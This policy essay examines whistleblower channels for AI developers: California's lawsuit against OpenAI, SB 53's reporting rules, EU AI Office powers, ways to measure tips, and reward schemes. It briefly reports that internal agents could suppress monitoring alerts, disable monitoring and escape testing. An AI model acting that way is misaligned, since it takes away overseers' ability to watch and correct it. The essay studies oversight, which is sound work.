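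Much of the evidence in California's complaint against OpenAI comes from the company's own publications. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The complaint also cites OpenAI's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

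The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who had warned publicly of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Their warning helps the state argue that the danger is serious and that people at the company recognised it. But it is a prediction about the industry, so it does not prove that OpenAI ignored a particular alert or misled a particular customer.

Nothing public shows that a confidential tip contributed to the case, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the state would have good reason to hide one. The complaint suggests that investigators had no well-placed insider, since they still lacked a full account of the incidents when they sued, and the figure of 80 came from OpenAI.

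OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General. If the dispute over the subpoena reaches that stage, the court will have to decide whether a few dozen redacted messages count as constructive engagement. The lawsuit also gives the state another way to obtain records, because both sides can demand documents and question witnesses before trial.

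### A grave danger that breaks no law

The hardest tip to act on is a true and urgent one that doesn't report a breach. Suppose the researcher who found that a new model gives expert help with making a pathogen tells all three authorities that the company will release the model in ten days with weak safeguards. The company has said nothing false and has followed its framework, which leaves the release decision to management.

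The Attorney General could phone the company and ask it to wait, which is quick but works only if the company agrees. He could also ask a court to stop the release as a threatened public nuisance, the approach he is already trying against OpenAI. The state would have to persuade a judge that serious harm was likely, and it would have little time to gather evidence beyond what the researcher had supplied. The company would see that evidence and might well recognise its source.

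The Attorney General's 2025 agreement applies only to OpenAI. If the committee that the agreement requires had not reviewed the model's safety, he could try to enforce that commitment even if the release broke no statute.

Cal OES can do less. It can warn the Governor, pass the report to another agency and help hospitals and emergency services prepare, but it has no clear power to delay a release. Preparing may still be worthwhile when the danger is a disease, although ten days is not much time.

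The AI Office has the strongest powers, if the model poses systemic risk and is on the EU market. Many dangers that break no California law would still breach the AI Act, because Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model to investigate a systemic risk even without evidence of a breach. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Office can require the provider to reduce the risk, and Article 93 also lets it restrict or withdraw the model.

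These powers are much less certain before release, when the model may not yet be on the EU market. The Office could still question the company informally about a planned European launch. It would also have difficulty finishing an evaluation in ten days, so it might be able to act only after people had started using the model.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Under that rule, an employee who saw test agents escape could have reported a failure to monitor them as a breach, without having to predict mass casualties. The rule would not help with the pathogen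 model, because that danger comes from what users might do after release. OpenAI made the proposal in the last days of the legislative session, and the Legislature does not appear to have adopted it.

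## Judging whether a channel works

An authority can open a whistleblower form in a few weeks, but it may need years to learn whether the right people trust it. The number of reports received means little unless the authority also says who sent them, how quickly officials replied and what happened next.

### Six things to count

| Measure | How to count it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Reports and separate senders, each year | One person who files hundreds |
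| Share within remit | Reports about matters the authority has power over, divided by all reports | A vague form that attracts general complaints |
| Share from insiders | Reports from people who work or have worked for the developer or its contractors | Anonymous senders whose connection nobody can confirm |
| Time to first reply | Median number of days until an official answers, with unanswered reports listed separately | Automatic acknowledgements |
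| Share leading to a formal step | Reports that contributed to a demand for documents, a model evaluation, a lawsuit or a fine | Problems that a phone call solves |
| Retaliation complaints | Complaints by people who used the channel, and how each one ended | Private settlements and arbitration |

The share of reports that lead to action depends on which reports an authority counts. Suppose an authority receives 60 reports in a year, of which 24 fall within its remit. Insiders sent 15 of those 24, and five of the 15 led to a demand for documents. The authority could truthfully say that 8% of its reports led to a formal step, or that a third of insiders' reports within its remit did. The second figure is more useful to an engineer deciding whether to file.

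A few people can also inflate the total. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), but two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Regulators can solve this by counting senders as well as reports, although they can't always tell when two anonymous reports came from the same person.

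The median describes a typical reply time better than the average does. If officials answer nine people after five days and the tenth after 200, the median is five days, but the average is more than 24. The AI Office has already set itself time limits for confirming receipt and giving feedback, so it could publish how often it meets each one.

Formal steps take much longer. A tip that arrives in November 2026 might contribute to a fine in 2029, so the authority should follow each year's reports as a group instead of dividing this year's fines by this year's tips. It should also record informal results, because persuading a company by phone to run a missing test achieves more than sending a formal letter and never reading the answer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority separates reports that led to significant action, such as restricting a firm's permissions, from those that led to a lesser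 step, such as a letter or a visit, and those that only informed its work.

An authority should also publish how many cases it closes without enforcement action. Cooley's *SEC Announces FY2025 Enforcement Results Emphasizing Focus on Fraud* (2026) notes that the SEC disclosed this number for the first time. It closed 1,095 matters this way, compared with 456 enforcement actions filed that year. Many of those matters probably started without a tip, so the figure doesn't measure how often whistleblowers' tips fail. But a similar figure from an AI supervisor would show whether it investigates at all.

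Total penalties are a poor measure because one case can dominate them. The SEC obtained orders for a record $17.9 billion in the same year, but $14.9 billion of that came from a single judgment over a Ponzi scheme. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) puts the next year's total at about $1.1 billion from 348 actions and reports that the agency's enforcement leaders say they do not measure success by case counts or dollar amounts. Their view is reasonable, but it is also convenient in a year when both fell.

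Retaliation is the hardest of the six to track because employees take complaints about it to a court or another agency, not to the supervisor. Retaliation could be common even if complaints were few, because almost nobody can prove why an employee was dismissed, as Sayidali and colleagues say of a recent case at OpenAI. The supervisor could use the inbox to ask each reporter, after six months and again after a year, whether anything had happened to them at work.

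### Why a low count is hard to read

The number of reports depends on how many breaches happen, how often someone inside notices, and how often that person tells the authority. If developers commit 40 breaches, and staff notice 20 of them and report two, the authority receives two reports. It would receive the same number if developers committed only two breaches and staff noticed and reported both.

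A high number of reports can be a good sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, found that US companies whose employees used internal hotlines more had fewer pending lawsuits and paid less in settlements. This is probably because employees who trust a hotline report problems early enough for someone to fix them, though well-run companies may simply have both better hotlines and fewer problems.

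The number of reports can also change for reasons unrelated to wrongdoing. The European Ombudsman (2026) handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54% more than the year before, while its inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492. The Ombudsman believes part of the rise in complaints came from AI tools recommending it to people who asked for help. If chatbots started recommending the AI Office's form, its report count could rise in the same way, and the share of reports within the Office's remit would probably fall.

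California's law itself reduces the number of reports. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* argues that many well-known insiders who spoke out could have been lawfully fired, because their job title was not covered or because they caught a problem before it did any harm. That goes too far for people who report a breach of SB 53, since the law protects every employee who does so. But the argument is fair for dangers that break no law, which most staff have good reason not to report.

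Fear of reporting lowers the number of tips, just as good behaviour does. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October said the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. If they are right and tips about OpenAI stop next year, the count will be the same as if the company had solved its problems.

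A supervisor can tell these explanations apart by checking whether it had already received tips about breaches it discovered in other ways. Suppose it learns of 20 breaches from company reports and its own inspections, and insiders had already told it about four of them. The channel then catches roughly one breach in five. If the supervisor received valid tips about ten different breaches in all, there were probably around 50 in total (10 divided by one fifth), including some that nobody has found.

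Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that tips and inspections find breaches independently, which is doubtful because obvious breaches are easier for both to find. The true total is therefore likely to be higher than the estimate, and the share of breaches the channel catches lower. With only a handful of AI developers, the numbers will also be too small for a precise estimate. Still, a result of none out of 20 would be hard to dismiss, and the supervisor could calculate it without revealing any individual report.

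The authority could also pay an independent group to ask developers' staff whether they know the channel exists, whether they think the law covers them, and whether they have ever kept quiet about something reportable. The employer should not run the survey, because a frank answer to the last question could identify the person who gave it.

### What California and the EU must publish

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must produce an annual report on whistleblowers for the Legislature and the Governor, under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Each one must contain "anonymized and aggregated information" about the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed since the previous annual report.

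The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, a covered employee's confidentiality, public safety or national security, and anything another law prohibits him from disclosing. The section doesn't mention reply times, the share of tips that led to an investigation, or retaliation. He may include them if they can be aggregated safely, but a single number might be enough to comply.

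Even that number could be misleading. It includes only reports from covered employees, so it would leave out even a good report from a contractor or from a server engineer outside that group. Anonymous callers may never say whether they are covered, and the section does not explain how to classify them.

The statute also requires information only about reports that have been "reviewed." If 30 covered employees call the hotline and the office reviews ten of their reports before it writes its own, it doesn't have to mention the other 20. Readers of the first report should therefore check whether the Attorney General also gives the number received and the number still awaiting review. The public won't be able to check the figures against the originals, because SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests.

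If there are very few reports, the Attorney General may be able to publish little without breaching confidentiality. If he disclosed that one covered employee had reported a skipped biological weapons test, the company would know that somebody had talked. He could instead give a range, such as "fewer than ten", combine several years, or brief a legislative committee in private if the law allows it.

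Cal OES has to produce a similar annual report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The two reports will be more useful read together. If developers report several incidents in a year and no employee reports anything, either the staff were satisfied that the company had told the state, or they did not know about the hotline or did not trust it.

The same section could make it harder to compare years. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. If legislators widen those definitions, more employees will be covered and the count may rise even if companies behave no differently.

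Article 27 of the Whistleblower Directive requires EU countries to send the Commission yearly statistics, if they hold them centrally, on the reports national authorities receive, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, and any money recovered. The Commission's AI Office appears to have no equivalent duty, and the Commission does not appear to have published these figures for its own AI whistleblowing tool.

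### The Commission's older tools

According to an article by AI CERTs, a vendor, the Commission's Digital Markets Act tool received 20 reports in 2024 and its antitrust channel receives about 100 messages a year. This is the best available comparison, but the figures need checking against the Commission's own reports. The Commission does not appear to have published a figure for its Digital Services Act tool.

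Those two numbers are closer than they look. The Digital Markets Act tool opened at the end of April 2024, so its 20 reports arrived in eight months, when the law applied to only seven companies. That is an annual rate of about four reports per company. The antitrust channel takes messages about every company that does business in the EU, so 100 a year is a very low rate per company.

But the Commission has another way to hear from cartel members. The first company to confess to a secret cartel can escape its fine entirely, and such confessions have started many cases. The Commission can therefore learn about cartels even when its antitrust whistleblower channel receives few tips. The AI Act offers no immunity to a developer that confesses first, so the AI Office depends more on tips from individuals.

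Neither figure shows how many messages came from insiders or how many led to a case. AI CERTs says that some analysts see the volume as under-use, while others see it as a sign that only motivated insiders write in. Both readings fit the figures, so the Commission should publish those counts too.

### What studies of corporate fraud found

Research on financial fraud offers better evidence that insiders help. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases that the companies did not disclose themselves. Auditors exposed about 10% and the SEC about 7%, although finding fraud is much closer to their job.

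In 82% of the cases that named the employee who exposed the wrongdoing, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Insiders also seem to help once an investigation is under way. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2018) combined government data on employees' allegations with US enforcement actions over false financial reporting. In cases with a whistleblower, penalties for companies and their staff were higher, executives' prison sentences were longer, and regulators started proceedings sooner. The researchers controlled for other likely causes of large penalties but could not rule out that employees are more likely to report the worst frauds.

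The SEC's report describes a case in which a whistleblower explained complicated transactions, named the main witnesses and documents, and helped staff prepare subpoenas. An insider at an AI developer could give the same help to the AI Office or to California.

The numbers from accounting fraud do not carry over to AI. Accounting fraud has settled definitions and a long record of convictions, so researchers can tell which cases were real. AI has no such record. No regulator appears to have fined a developer for skipping a safety evaluation, and lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal testing. If the AI Office closes most of its tips without action in 2027, the reason may be unclear law rather than bad tips.

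AI staff are probably less willing to report than the fraud studies suggest, because they have few other places to work. An accountant who loses a job for reporting fraud can look for work at thousands of companies, while a specialist in testing frontier models has perhaps half a dozen comparable employers. The industry's small size also makes anonymity harder to keep, because fewer people could have known the reported facts. But a supervisor with so few companies to watch can follow up every serious tip, which the SEC cannot do.

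### Whether to pay for reports

The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a successful action with penalties above $1 million. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 offers a reward.

The same percentages would produce small rewards in California. A share of SB 53's maximum $1 million penalty would be between $100,000 and $300,000. For an employee who sees a one-in-five chance of that penalty, the expected reward would be $20,000 to $60,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement in 2024. To earn that much at the top rate, he would have had to expose seven violations that each drew the maximum penalty. A single SB 53 penalty would not qualify under the SEC's rule, because it cannot exceed $1 million.

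The EU's maximum fines for providers of general-purpose models are much larger than California's. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to 3% of it, or €600 million, and the SEC's formula of 10% to 30% would give a whistleblower between €60 million and €180 million of that. Copying the formula would therefore create a weak incentive in California and a very strong one in the EU. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, but an EU scheme would still need a cap.

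The case for paying whistleblowers starts with the risk to their careers. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, quotes the Senate committee that drafted the SEC programme as recognising that whistleblowers risk "career suicide". At best, protection against retaliation can replace lost pay, and only after a lawsuit. A reward can make reporting worthwhile for someone who expects never to work in the industry again.

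Evidence also suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare, where people who reveal fraud against the government can claim part of what it recovers, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were rarely available. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that larger incentives led to more lawsuits under the False Claims Act, the law that provides those rewards. The government also investigated the cases for longer and joined or settled a larger share of them, which suggests that the money did not mainly attract people with nothing to report.

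Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* cites a 2024 report in which the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, also found that rewards encourage whistleblowing. Both articles appeared on a site that campaigns for rewards, so its choice of evidence is unlikely to be neutral.

In 2014, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority reached the opposite conclusion. After looking at the American schemes, they told Parliament that they had found no empirical evidence that paying whistleblowers increased the number or quality of reports. They also worried about the cost, malicious reports and staff bypassing internal channels. The False Claims Act study came later and addresses their point about quality better than the other studies do. Britain's tax authority has since adopted its own reward scheme.

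The SEC has rules to limit some of these problems. It can raise an award for someone who used the company's internal system first and reduce it for someone who delayed reporting. In the 2025 financial year it reduced eight awards for delay and none for interfering with an internal system. It also barred five people from the programme for frivolous claims. But staff must still read many more claims than they pay. That year the agency denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48.

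Payments are also unpredictable. Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million in the following year, up from about $60 million. Wang had counted $88 million by August. Three people received nearly 90% of that, and more than half of the recipients got less than $500,000. An AI engineer therefore can't count on a large award. An award of $500,000 would replace less than a year's income for someone earning Anthropic's self-reported median pay of about $557,000.

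The more basic problem in AI is that paying whistleblowers a share of the penalty favors late reports over early ones. If a researcher's warning leads a company to delay a dangerous model, there may be no violation to punish and so no penalty to share. Someone who waits until the company has released the model and broken the law has a much better claim to a reward. Late reports do less damage in finance, where a court can order a company to repay investors, than in AI, where a model could cause harm that no court can reverse, such as an epidemic.

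A fixed payment would fit AI better. Britain's competition authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels, and an AI supervisor could pay for useful information whether or not a fine followed. It could also cover a whistleblower's salary and legal fees while a retaliation case is pending. The supervisor would need firm rules on what counts as useful, because it would be judging the value of tips about its own cases. Neither kind of payment would help people who want to remain unknown even to the authority, because it would have to know whom to pay.

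### What the public cases can show

The best-known warning of 2026 reached the public through X rather than a regulator's channel. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within days, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Coxon wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also quotes his warning, "do not underestimate the power of this technology."

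Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners in overseeing its models.

Neither the AI Office nor California's Attorney General could have done much with what Coxon said. He did not allege that Anthropic had broken a law or its safety framework, and a general risk of human extinction is not the "specific and substantial danger" that SB 53 requires. It is also doubtful that a pre-training researcher would be a covered employee. Coxon was making a political argument and needed an audience for it, so his case is not evidence that the confidential channels failed.

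The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the resignation with uniting three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate behind the same bill. By early October the former employee had repeated his warning in testimony and in a video, which CBS News headlined as the whistleblower "doubling down". A private message to an official in Brussels would have achieved none of this. But an engineer who knows of one skipped test could gain little from 115 million views and would lose any chance of staying anonymous.

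The cases of Coxon and the researchers OpenAI dismissed do not show that AI insiders prefer to speak in public, because people outside the authorities can see only the public cases. If 50 people had used the AI Office's inbox in the same month, newspapers would still have had only Coxon to write about. Coxon himself could have sent a confidential report about something else without the public knowing. Outsiders also cannot distinguish a tip that led a developer to run a missing test from one that no official ever opened.
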